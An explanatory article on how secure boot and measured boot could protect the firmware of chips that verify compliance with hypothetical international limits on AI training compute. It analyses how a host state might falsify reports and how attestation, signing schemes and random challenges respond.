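# Prevention or detection: secure boot and measured boot in chips that monitor AI treaties

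## What is a treaty monitoring chip, and why does its firmware matter?

A treaty monitoring chip produces evidence of whether a state is keeping an international agreement on artificial intelligence. It sits in a data centre, inside or next to the processors that train AI models, and sends out signed statements about what those processors did. Another government or an international body then decides whether to believe the statements. That decision depends heavily on the chip's firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip and controls what it can do and report, because a chip with altered firmware can send false statements that look genuine. The two standard ways to deal with altered firmware are secure boot, which prevents it from running, and measured boot, which lets it run but makes a record of it that an outsider can check.

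No such treaty exists as of late 2026, so claims about how these chips would serve one rest on proposals, models and analogies. The closest diplomatic effort is a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House announced in September 2026 (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said it aims to exchange practices for testing models and open an alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent also said that Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding appears in no written statement from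 the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

### A limit on training runs

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a single AI model. The number of operations is a rough measure of a training run's size. A cluster of 20,000 AI chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, does 8 × 10¹⁸ a second in total and reaches the limit after about 145 days. These figures are only an illustration, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar scale, with thousands of AI chips working for several months.

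The host state is the state that has the chips on its territory and whose compliance is in question. The verifier is the other party, or an international body, that checks the host's compliance. In a two-sided agreement, each state is the host for its own chips and the verifier for the other's. The verifier wants to learn of a breach early enough to respond. An honest host wants to prove that it is keeping to the limit without revealing its secrets, while a dishonest host wants its reports to look like an honest host's. According to Baker and colleagues, verification matters because a state may refuse to restrain itself if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it at a disadvantage.

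States could also agree to something weaker than a cap. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, describes a US-China agreement in which each side would have to declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let the other side monitor it, but could still go ahead with the run. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, which show traces of any interference. A jointly governed secretariat would compare reports of chip use with inventories of chips, and ask for access to a site when the evidence pointed to a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. The article's case depends on both states valuing warning more than surprise, and a state that expected a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly would have little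 reason to sign.

Monitoring chips could do only part of the verification in either agreement. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a state has described its declared uses of computing power accurately and checking that it has no undeclared uses. Chips can help with the first task and with accounting for all the computing done in known data centres. They can't reveal a secret data centre full of unmonitored chips, so the verifier would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and its own intelligence services to find one. Better algorithms also change how much capability a given amount of computing produces, as War on the Rocks notes, so a threshold can go out of date even if every chip counts operations correctly.

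### Inside the AI chip or attached to it

A monitoring chip can be a security block inside the AI chip itself. This position gives the closest view of what the AI chip is doing, and Baker and colleagues say it offers the most transparency of the approaches they compare. Some of the necessary features are already common in commercial chips because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. But a treaty would then depend on the AI chip's design and its maker, and states might have to replace chips whose security is too weak.

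The alternative is a separate device attached to the AI chip. It could be a network tap, which intercepts the data that AI chips exchange and checks it against the declared workload. It could also be a second processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes. An attached device can be designed mainly for security, and some versions could be added to AI chips already in use. The strongest versions need new hardware around the AI chip, according to Baker and colleagues. An attached device also raises the question of whether the AI chip can keep working when the monitor is off, which hardly arises for a built-in block.

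In either position, a single chip monitors only a small part of a large training run. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the chips to exchange authenticated messages and combine their figures into one claim, such as that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations to train, without revealing the exact total.

### Firmware, hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Firmware matters because it processes every figure the verifier receives. Suppose the host state in the example carries out a forbidden run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and its engineers alter the firmware on all 20,000 monitoring chips so that each reports six operations for every ten performed. The verifier adds up the reports and gets 0.9 × 10²⁶, which is under the limit. If the altered firmware can still use the chips' signing keys, each false report carries a genuine signature.

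The host could get the same result by altering only 6,667 chips if those chips reported nothing at all. That is still a third of the cluster, so if the verifier could reliably learn which firmware was running on ten randomly chosen chips, its chance of missing every altered chip would be (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. Learning this reliably is the difficult part, and the tools for it are hashes and signatures.

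A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that matches a given hash, so a short string can stand in for millions of bytes of code. When a chip hashes its firmware at start-up, the recorded hash is called a measurement. The verifier compares it with a reference value, the hash that the approved firmware should produce. A mismatch shows that the chip loaded something else, but not whether the other code is a one-line bug fix or a program written to cheat.

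A digital signature shows who vouches for a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the message (in practice, usually the message's hash), and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits that message and no other. Monitoring chips need signatures for two jobs. First, the signing authority, meaning the party or parties whose keys can approve firmware, signs the firmware before it reaches the chip, and the chip can then check that signature. Second, the chip uses its own private key to sign what it sends out. A signed statement of the chip's measurements is called an attestation. A valid signature on firmware proves only that the authority approved it, so signed firmware can still contain flaws.

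Firmware loads in stages, and each stage can check the next, but nothing runs before the first stage to check it. The chip's first code and keys are called the root of trust, and manufacturers typically put them in memory that nobody can rewrite. Every later check depends on them. If the host state's own factory made the chips, it could build in a root of trust that reports the reference value whatever firmware it has loaded. Every attestation would then match, so a match would not show which firmware the chip was running. Baker and colleagues therefore count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for monitoring inside AI chips, and they list checking a scan of a finished chip against its published design as an open research task. Petrie and colleagues propose that every party monitor the supply chain and inspect an open-source design.

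### The owner is the party under suspicion

Most of this technology comes from ordinary computer security, where it protects the machine's owner. A company buys a server with secure boot to stop criminals from planting malicious code on it. The attacker is usually far away or has only a few minutes alone with the machine, and the company wants the protection to work.

Under a treaty, the party with physical possession of the chip is the party being checked. The host state controls the building, the power supply and the network cable. It can take a monitoring chip to a laboratory, open it up, ruin it and try again on the next one. A domestic electricity meter is in a similar position, since it sits in the customer's house and measures the customer for somebody else's benefit, and some customers tamper with it, though they don't have semiconductor laboratories. Baker and colleagues require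 methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation, and they judge that monitoring on or around the chip will probably be possible to circumvent until research has advanced a good deal.

One response is to make the chip tamper-responsive, so that interference causes it to erase its keys or disable itself. Petrie and colleagues would seal the AI chip and its monitor in a single enclosure that wipes the signing key if someone tries to break in, and could also destroy the AI chip. They would keep the circuit that does this separate from the processor that runs the firmware, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

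That last precaution protects the host, which has its own reasons to distrust the device. War on the Rocks points out that information about chips, networks and workloads could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The article therefore calls for monitoring in which the host can confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. Most of this also depends on the firmware, because the code that counts operations could, with some additions, copy out a laboratory's secrets. An honest host may want to know exactly what is running on the chip as much as the verifier does, and neither would want the other to have sole power to change it.

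### One altered chip, two outcomes

The two designs respond differently when the host state installs unapproved firmware on a monitoring chip. Under secure boot, the chip checks for an approved signature, finds none and does not start, so the verifier receives no report from it. Under measured boot, the chip hashes the new firmware, records the hash and starts. Its next attestation contains a measurement that differs from the reference value, so the verifier can learn that the firmware has changed. However, the host controls the cable and may withhold the attestation. Both outcomes assume that the root of trust is sound.

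Firmware control determines which code may run on the monitoring chip, while a workload rule limits what computation the AI chip may perform. Discussions of AI verification often confuse the two, but preventing or detecting unauthorized firmware does not establish whether anyone has broken the limit on training. At each level, a design can either prevent violations or only detect them, which gives four combinations.

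| Unapproved firmware | Prohibited training run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prevents it | Chip prevents it | Only signed firmware starts, and that firmware halts any run that reaches 10²⁶ operations |
| Chip prevents it | Chip only detects it | Only signed firmware starts; it counts operations and reports the total, and the run continues |
| Chip only detects it | Chip prevents it | Any firmware starts and the chip attests to its hash; the approved version halts a run at the limit |
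| Chip only detects it | Chip only detects it | Any firmware starts and the chip attests to its hash; the verifier accepts the reported total only if the hash matches |

The workload column depends on what the approved firmware does. Petrie and colleagues' processor could take either position in it, because its firmware can either just verify claims about the AI chip or also enforce rules on it, such as requiring an unexpired licence for any computation above a certain size. They also suggest that a processor that misses its regular firmware update, due perhaps every three months, should block the AI chip entirely. This safeguard would link the two levels, because a lapse in firmware would stop all workloads, lawful or not.

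The levels need to be kept apart because a forbidden training run and altered firmware can each occur without the other. A host could start a forbidden run without touching the approved firmware. Secure boot would have worked, and in the case shown in the second row of the table, the run would continue while the chip counted it. Or a technician could install an unapproved repair on a chip that has never taken part in a forbidden run. Whether the repair itself breaches the agreement depends on the text the two states have signed. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a party that obstructs verification. A treaty could presume that the party is hiding a real violation, or it could define the obstruction itself as a procedural violation. Altered firmware could be treated similarly, though under the first option the technician's repair would be presumed to hide a violation that never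 happened.

The prevention in the third row is weaker than it looks, because the chip halts a large training run only while the host leaves the approved firmware in place. A host that no longer minds being detected can install a version without the limit and continue training. The mismatched hash would reveal the change but would not stop the run.

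## How does secure boot block unauthorized firmware, and where does it fail?

Under secure boot, a host that wants to run firmware without the training limit must either get the signing authority's agreement or bypass the signature check.

### One start-up, step by step

When a technician in the host's data centre switches on one of the 20,000 monitoring chips, its processor first runs its root of trust, a short program in read-only memory. This program copies the next stage of firmware, along with a signature and a public key, from ordinary flash memory into memory inside the chip. It copies the firmware before checking it because someone could otherwise swap the firmware in flash after the check but before it runs.

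The first code must also confirm that the public key is the right one, since anyone can make a key pair and sign firmware with it. The chip keeps a reference for this check in fuses, tiny links that nobody can restore once the factory has blown them. The reference can be the key itself or just its hash. Storing the hash saves space, because a 3,072-bit key needs 12 times as many fuses as a 256-bit hash. The 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US standards agency NIST, allows either option for the keys that check firmware updates.

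The first code to run hashes the supplied public key and compares the result with the hash stored in fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and if the signature is valid, it hands control to the firmware. That firmware holds the key for the next stage and repeats the signature check. The chain ends with the program that counts the AI chip's operations and signs the reports. If even one bit of any stage has been changed, that stage's signature check fails and the counting program never runs.

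The classic description of this chain is AEGIS, a start-up process for IBM personal computers that Arbaugh, Farber and Smith set out in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (1996) and published as a conference paper in 1997. They credit a researcher named Yee with the first design, in which a separate cryptographic processor took control of the machine before anything else ran. AEGIS needed only modified start-up firmware and an inexpensive memory board. Its logic fits in two lines:

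I₀ = true

Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ ∧ Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

Here Iᵢ is the integrity of level i, Lᵢ₊₁ is the code of the next level, Vᵢ is the check that level i performs on it, and ∧ means "and". For the third level, this gives I₃ = V₀(L₁) ∧ V₁(L₂) ∧ V₂(L₃), so one failed check makes everything above it untrustworthy. Arbaugh and colleagues estimated that the checks would add only 0.17 seconds to the start-up of a 90 MHz Pentium computer.

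The first line of the formula contains no check because AEGIS assumes the lowest level is trustworthy. Arbaugh and colleagues state that they assume the attacker is unable or unwilling to replace the motherboard or the start-up firmware on it. Treaty designers can't assume this about a host state that possesses the chips.

Most PCs and servers now have a version of this chain called Secure Boot, part of the UEFI standard for start-up firmware. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware checks each component against a deny list and then an allow list, and a component on neither list does not run. The machine may still start without a blocked component if that component isn't essential. This is sensible for a PC with a spare disk controller, but a monitoring chip that started without its operation counter would be worse than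 one that didn't start.

### Old versions and compromised keys

A signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the firmware it covers. Suppose the signing authority approves version 7 of the monitoring firmware, then approves version 8 to fix a flaw that let the operator falsify the count. Version 7 still has its genuine signature, so the host could reinstall it and pass every check described so far. Rollback protection prevents this. The signed part of each firmware file includes a version number, and the chip stores the minimum number it will accept in a counter that can only go up, often a row of fuses. Once version 8 has started successfully, the chip raises the minimum to 8 and rejects version 7.

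This makes mistakes harder to undo. If version 8 crashes under heavy load, the operator can't simply reinstall version 7, though NIST notes that returning to an earlier version is sometimes the way to recover from a bad update. The fuses also run out. With an update every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, a row of 64 would last 16 years, or longer if the counter moved only for security repairs. Since the counter doesn't move until the chip receives the new version, a host that never installs version 8 can keep running version 7 unless the old firmware expires.

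Revocation withdraws approval from a key or a specific piece of firmware. A chip might hold the hashes of four public keys, each with a fuse that can permanently retire the key. PCs mostly rely on the deny list, which has been hard to manage. Sarvepalli (2023), in *Securing UEFI*, notes that storage for the list is limited and that blocking a supplier's stolen certificate could make every computer with that supplier's component unusable. The industry body that publishes the list therefore hesitates to add entries that would disrupt many users. Published copies of the list can also differ. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found that the industry body's list lacked some entries in Microsoft's list, which left manufacturers that used the industry body's list exposed to a known bypass for more than six months.

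Under a treaty, notice that a key has been revoked would have to reach the chip through a network the host controls. The host could hold back the notice for as long as the compromised key was useful to it.

### What the chip does when a check fails

NIST's final *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) recommend that a machine be protected against unauthorized firmware changes, detect those that still occur, and recover from them. Protection consists mainly of accepting only signed updates. The draft guidelines classify the check at start-up as detection. This differs from detection in arms control, because the chip can detect a change without anyone else learning of it.

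Designers have some choice about what happens after a failed check. Arbaugh and colleagues list three possible responses: warn and continue, refuse to use the component, or replace it with a good copy. They reject the first two for important network equipment, because a warning still lets bad code run and a refusal lets an attacker disable the machine by damaging one file. For a monitoring chip, at least four responses are worth considering, and each amounts to a different treaty policy.

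If the firmware fails the secure boot check, the monitoring chip can halt. The effect on the host depends on how the monitor connects to the AI chip. If the AI chip can work without its monitor, halting leaves the host with an unmonitored processor. If it can't, the treaty in effect bans unmonitored computing, and a single damaged file stops an AI chip that may have been doing lawful work.

After secure boot rejects firmware, the chip can load a recovery image, an approved copy of the firmware stored in a protected place. Monitoring then resumes without anyone having to decide anything, which suits an honest host whose update went wrong. But a dishonest host loses nothing by attempting to load unauthorized firmware and can try again. NIST warns that overwriting the rejected firmware can destroy evidence, and recommends keeping a copy where practical.

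Reduced operation lies between these two. *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, documentation from the chip maker Microchip, describes a limited image meant to let the system start an update. A treaty could also limit the AI chip's speed until an inspector or a signed repair arrives. At a tenth of its normal speed, the example cluster would need about four years to reach 10²⁶ operations instead of 145 days, so the verifier would have time to investigate while some civilian work continued.

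Finally, the chip can disable itself, for instance by erasing its signing key, so that it stays out of use until the parties replace it or load a new key. An attempt to run unauthorized firmware then puts the chip out of use, but so does accidental corruption. NIST lists power failures and stray radiation among the causes of corrupted firmware. If one update in a thousand went wrong, a cluster of 20,000 chips would lose 20 in every round of updates.

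### Who signs the firmware

According to NIST, firmware for commercial devices is usually signed by the manufacturer of the device or the whole machine, or by a third party that both trust. A treaty could hardly rely on a company under the jurisdiction of one of the two governments. The host can't be the only signer either, because it could sign dishonest firmware. The alternative is a k-of-n scheme, in which n parties hold keys and at least k of them must sign. The first code to run on the chip could hold the hashes of all n public keys and start the next stage only if it found k valid signatures.

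If an update needs signatures from any k of n parties, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. Suppose there are five key holders, made up of the host, its rival and three other states. Researchers find a firmware flaw that lets an operator falsify the count, and an urgent patch is ready, but the host is exploiting the flaw and won't sign. Suppose each of the other four has a 90% chance of reviewing and signing the patch within a day, and the host has a 5% chance of stealing each of their keys over the treaty's life. Both figures are invented, and the calculation treats the four parties as independent.

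| Signatures required | Refusals that block an update | Chance of approving the patch in a day without the host | Chance that the host can approve its own firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 99.6% | 18.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 94.8% | 1.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 65.6% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0% | 0.0006% |

Requiring three of five signatures does well on both counts. But it lets the host and two of the other states approve firmware over the rival's objection, or the rival and two others approve firmware that the host believes will spy on it. Two hostile governments would probably each insist that their signature be required. A rule that required both of them plus one of the other three would prevent either from being outvoted. It would also let the host block the patch alone, and the host would lose nothing by refusing, since the flawed version would keep running.

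One solution is to separate the power to withdraw firmware from the power to introduce it. Three of the other four key holders could be allowed to retire version 7 in an emergency, but not to install anything new. Chips that received the order would then do whatever the treaty prescribed for a failed check, such as running at reduced speed, until both governments had signed a replacement. This would give the host a reason to sign, though it could still try to keep the order from reaching the chips.

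### How secure boot has failed

Most of the documented failures come from PCs and servers, and many didn't involve a flaw in the cryptography. In April 2023 a ransomware group released 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the data included four private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking firmware with a key whose hash is stored in the hardware. Those keys affected 116 MSI devices, and another 27 keys for signing firmware images affected 57 products. A leak the previous year had exposed keys for 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Anyone with such a key can sign firmware that the affected machines accept as genuine. Owners can't easily replace a Boot Guard key, because its hash is in the hardware's fuses. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding leaked keys in firmware released in 2025.

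Test keys have caused a similar problem on a larger scale. Firmware suppliers give manufacturers sample keys for development, often with "DO NOT TRUST" in the name, and some manufacturers shipped products without replacing them. The security company Binarly named the problem PKfail and set up a website where people could submit firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports that 791 of 10,095 firmware images (7.8%) contained such a key, including images from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines as well as ordinary computers. The number of device models known to be affected rose from 513 to 972, according to Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw now affects 972 devices and 791 firmware*. People chose what to submit, so the 7.8% is not an estimate for all computers. Not every sample key became public, either; the one that Pagani describes as leaked accounted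 for 230 of the images. But the CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) confirms that no automatic safeguard kept these keys out of finished products.

A treaty could avoid some of these problems because it would need only a few keys, which could be stored in guarded hardware, and inspectors could check for test keys before any chip went into service. But state intelligence services would target the keys, and a thief with one stolen set could run unauthorized firmware on every chip of the same design. Under a k-of-n rule, which requires k of n keyholders to sign the firmware, the thief would need to steal keys from several of them.

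Attackers can also exploit flaws in approved firmware. BlackLotus, malicious software that takes over a PC during start-up, relied on a flaw in a genuine, signed component of Windows. The remedy was to add the vulnerable versions to the deny list, but there were so many that the list exceeded the available memory on many devices, according to the NSA. Some older devices had also run short of space for the list after BootHole, a flaw in several generations of a program that starts Linux. A monitoring chip with a single line of firmware could avoid this problem by storing a minimum version number, which takes far less memory than a list of every bad version. The chip would still be vulnerable from the time a flaw is discovered until the repair is installed. Sarvepalli expects firmware repairs to take longer than the 150 days typical of other software, because they may pass through several companies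 before they reach the user.

A flaw in the first code is harder to deal with, because nobody can change this code, which keeps attackers from altering it but also prevents repairs. NIST advises manufacturers to weigh that benefit against that drawback before they put code in memory that nobody can update. For a treaty, fixing the flaw might require replacing all 20,000 chips, and monitoring would be in doubt until the last one was gone. Designers can lower the risk by keeping the first code short and letting both sides examine it before manufacture.

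In a fault attack, the attacker physically disturbs a chip during the firmware check, for example through its power supply, causing an error that makes the chip accept firmware it should have rejected. The attacker needs the chip on a bench and usually has to attack each one separately, which is a serious obstacle for a criminal but less of one for a state. If each chip took an hour, ten benches running day and night could get through a third of the example cluster in 28 days. The host might have to repeat the work after every restart, and a tamper-responsive enclosure would make each attempt riskier.

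It may also be possible to turn secure boot off. The NSA notes that some machines, particularly custom-built ones, arrive with it disabled, and that others are in a setup, audit or permissive mode in which it blocks nothing. Owners want to be able to turn it off for testing and repairs. For the same reason, NIST allows devices to accept an update without the usual signature check if someone proves they are physically present, perhaps by pressing a button inside the case. The button keeps out remote attackers, but on a treaty chip it would let the host's own technicians install firmware that the signing authority hasn't approved. The design would therefore have to leave out both the button and the off setting.

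### What the verifier can see

The NSA advises owners to test new machines on arrival, confirm that Secure Boot is on and enforcing, and compare the stored keys with the expected ones. It also describes giving each especially sensitive device its own top-level key, though certain changes must then be signed separately for each device. These are good precautions for an owner, who can run the checks on the machine itself, but a verifier abroad would depend on the host's staff to run them. The NSA says that Secure Boot cannot by itself prove its state to an outsider, although a separate security chip can record its settings.

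Computers infected with BlackLotus continued to show Secure Boot as active and enforcing after it had stopped blocking unauthorized code. A monitoring chip in the same condition would start normally, respond to requests and send correctly signed reports with false totals. If secure boot were the verifier's only evidence about the firmware, the verifier could not tell this chip from an uncompromised one.

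When secure boot rejects firmware and halts the chip, the verifier may not find out. NIST's draft guidelines recommend that devices be able to log such events but don't require it, so a chip could meet the guidelines and keep no record of what it rejected. The verifier then couldn't tell an attempt to install unauthorized firmware from a power cut. To prevent this, a treaty would have to require the chip to log the rejection before it halts, in memory the host can't erase, and to send the log to the verifier the next time it starts successfully.

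## How does measured boot expose unauthorized firmware, and where does it fail?

Measured boot produces a log at every start-up and lets the verifier check that nobody has edited it. The chip runs every stage, approved or not, but first stores the stage's hash where later stages can't erase it.

The standard example of measured boot uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that Windows 11 requires. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a specification from the industry consortium Trusted Computing Group (TCG), allows a machine to enter any state, including an insecure one, but requires it to report that state accurately and leaves another party to decide how to respond.

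### Three measured stages

Suppose a monitoring chip loads three stages after its root of trust: a loader, an operating system and the program that counts operations. It also has a protected register, which returns to zero when the chip restarts. Before each stage runs, the code already running hashes it and sends the hash to the register, which updates by a fixed rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

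H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. TCG calls this operation "extend", and apart from a reset it is the only way to change the register. With measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register finishes at:

R₃ = H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃)

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this toy example replaces H with a function that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The approved loader has a measurement of 12, the operating system 45 and the counting program 83.

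| Start-up | After the loader | After the next stage | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved stages in the right order | 12 | 29 | 86 |
| Altered operating system, measuring 46 | 12 | 30 | 93 |
| Approved stages, last two swapped | 12 | 67 | 14 |

A host could beat the toy rule by loading a program whose measurement is 76 after the altered operating system, because 7 × 30 + 76 also ends in 86. The same trick isn't practical against SHA-256.

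The altered operating system can't hide its own measurement, because the loader puts that measurement in the register before the operating system runs, and the operating system can add to the register but can't remove anything. It could still record the approved measurement, 83, for the next stage and then run a different counting program. The final value would be 93 whether it ran the approved program or the different one. A verifier who finds one unfamiliar measurement therefore has no reason to believe the ones after it.

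The final value shows that something changed but not which stage, so the chip also keeps an event log that lists each stage and its measurement. The log can be stored in ordinary memory. The verifier repeats the extend calculation using the log's entries, and if the host has edited any of them, the result won't match the register.

### The report to the verifier

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334, divides this process into roles. An Attester produces evidence about itself, a Verifier assesses the evidence, and a Relying Party acts on the result. Under a treaty, the monitoring chip would be the Attester, an inspectorate could be the Verifier, and the Relying Party would be the government deciding whether to keep restraining its own AI development. An Endorser vouches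 for the chip's hardware and keys, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the expected hashes. A manufacturer can do both jobs for a commercial product, but rival governments would have to agree on who does them.

The verifier starts an exchange by sending the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with a digest of its registers and returns the signed statement, which TCG calls a quote, along with the event log. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a registered chip, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it just sent. If the host sends a copy of last month's report, the nonce check fails because the copy contains the old nonce. The verifier then replays the log and compares each entry with its reference value.

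The chip also must not sign reports that the host has written. To enforce this, a TPM starts each of its own statements with a fixed marker. Its attestation key signs only digests that the TPM has computed, and the TPM won't approve any outside data for signing that begins with the marker.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tested these checks on an emulated TPM. A good, fresh quote passed. When one measurement changed, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference. An old quote failed against a new nonce. Sokolov also included the hash of a separate record in the signed data, and a forged version of that record failed the check. A monitoring chip could attach its operation count to its attestation in the same way, so that the host couldn't pair a genuine attestation with a different total. The experiment used one emulated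 machine, so it is evidence that the protocol works as designed, but not that real hardware would resist a determined host.

With 20,000 chips, the verifier might not want a separate connection to each. Birkholz and colleagues describe routers in which one unit collects signed evidence from all the others and passes it on, and a data centre could do the same over a single supervised link. They also describe two alternatives to the nonce. The chip could sign the time, if it has a clock that the verifier trusts, or a trusted source could periodically send the same identifier to every chip, so the verifier would not have to track thousands of nonces.

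A nonce proves only that the signature is recent. If a chip started in January and answers a challenge in June, it sends measurements from January with a new signature. The report also reveals the firmware version to anyone who intercepts it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that attackers can use this to find devices with weak firmware, so a host would probably want its reports encrypted.

### Where the reference value comes from

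A verifier that gets its reference value from the firmware's supplier has to trust that the supplier compiled the firmware from the source code it published. A reproducible build removes the need for this trust, because anyone who compiles the published source with the published instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash.

Compiling the same source code twice often produces firmware with different hashes, because the compiler may insert the date or the name of a folder on the developer's machine. Developers prevent this by using the same compiler version, settings, dates and file order each time. The host, its rival and any third country could then each compile the monitoring firmware on their own computers. If they all got the same hash, they could adopt it as the reference value.

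Matching hashes show that the firmware matches its source, but the source may still contain a flaw nobody has noticed. A compromised compiler could also insert hidden code into everything it compiles. If every party used it, they would all get the same hash for the same compromised firmware. The parties could reduce this risk by independently building the compiler from its source code, starting with different older compilers.

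The verifier needs more reference values when firmware differs from chip to chip or is being updated. If the firmware file included each chip's serial number, 20,000 chips would have 20,000 different measurements, so designers would have to keep such data out of the measured code or record it separately. During an update, the verifier would have to accept both the old and new versions. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this by letting a verifier check whether a measurement belongs to a set of acceptable values. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a 2026 draft format for sending reference values to verifiers.

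Publishing the source may not be acceptable, especially if the measurement includes a laboratory's private code. In that case, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides jointly emulate a compliant start-up on a system that keeps the code confidential, and take the reference measurements from the emulation. Each side would then need its own reasons to trust that system.

The chip could record who signed each stage instead of its hash. The verifier would then need a much shorter list, but it couldn't tell a sound version from a flawed one by the same signer. TCG notes that withdrawing approval from a specific piece of code often requires recording both the signer and the details of the code.

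### Keys that depend on the firmware

A TPM uses the same attestation key whatever firmware the machine has loaded, so the verifier must check the measurements to detect a change. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), another design from the Trusted Computing Group, makes the key depend on the firmware.

Each chip has its own random device secret, which only the root of trust can read. At start-up, the root of trust hashes the first stage of firmware and combines the result with the device secret, in simplified form:

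firmware secret = H(device secret || measurement)

The chip's boot code gives the firmware a secret that depends on both the firmware's code and the chip's device secret, and locks the device secret until the next restart. The firmware derives its signing key from the secret it received, so the same firmware on the same chip always gets the same key. Altered firmware gets a different key, and it can't calculate the approved version's key without the device secret. It can still run and send reports, but it can't sign them as the approved version.

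An approved update also changes the key, so the verifier needs to know that the new key belongs to the same chip. Designers usually solve this with layers. A small lower layer that rarely changes keeps a stable key and uses it to sign a certificate stating the measurement and current public key of the layer above. Updates to the upper layer produce a new certificate without changing the chip's identity. DICE also needs very little hardware, which would suit a small security block inside an AI chip.

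The protection fails if someone else has a copy of the device secret. A manufacturer that kept one could calculate the key for any firmware and sign as the approved version. Generating the secret inside the chip would avoid this, provided both sides could inspect how the chip generates it. Approved firmware may also have a flaw that leaks its key, and the host could then load altered firmware and sign with the leaked key. If the flaw didn't also expose the lower layer or the device secret, a repaired version would have a new key that the host couldn't calculate from the leaked one, and the verifier could stop accepting the leaked key.

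### The gap between reports

Even a perfect report describes only the firmware from the most recent start-up. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) illustrates the problem with sensors that measure electricity use across a city. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".) If an operator checks the sensors' software once per billing cycle, someone can install software that falsifies the readings and restore the original just before each check.

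Random timing makes this riskier. Suppose challenges to a chip arrive at random at an average rate of r per hour, and the host swaps in altered firmware for t hours. The chance that no challenge arrives during the swap is:

P(escape) = e^(−rt)

If challenges come at random times, averaging one an hour, a three-hour firmware swap has a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%, of escaping detection. If they came exactly on the hour, the host could run altered firmware for most of every hour without being caught.

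| Average rate of challenges | 10-minute swap escapes | 3-hour swap escapes | 24-hour swap escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 99.3% | 88.2% | 36.8% |
| One an hour | 84.6% | 5.0% | under 0.0001% |
| Six an hour | 36.8% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

Short firmware swaps are hard to catch, but they would hide little computing. In the earlier example, the host silenced a third of its chips to hide a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the whole cluster about 217 days. The host would need altered firmware on those 6,667 chips throughout the run. Even if the verifier challenged each chip only once a month on average, about 48,000 challenges would reach altered chips.

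These figures apply only if the altered firmware is still in place when the chip answers. Because the challenge arrives over the host's own network, the host can detect it before the chip answers. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that malicious software could erase itself when it detects a request, even without knowing the schedule. The verifier could set a short deadline to prevent this. If restoring the approved firmware takes a minute, a ten-second deadline wouldn't leave enough time. Baker and colleagues list randomly timed queries with fast answers as an option, but warn that these may be incompatible with an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the outside world.

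A chip behind an air gap could time its own checks and hand over the results later. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes a device that uses a secret key to choose irregular intervals between measurements, with a timer that software on the device can't read. Designers can set a minimum interval, but a host that could detect a measurement would then know that no other would come for at least that long. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon argue that closing the gaps between measurements by repeating them more often would take so much processing time that the device's normal work could suffer.

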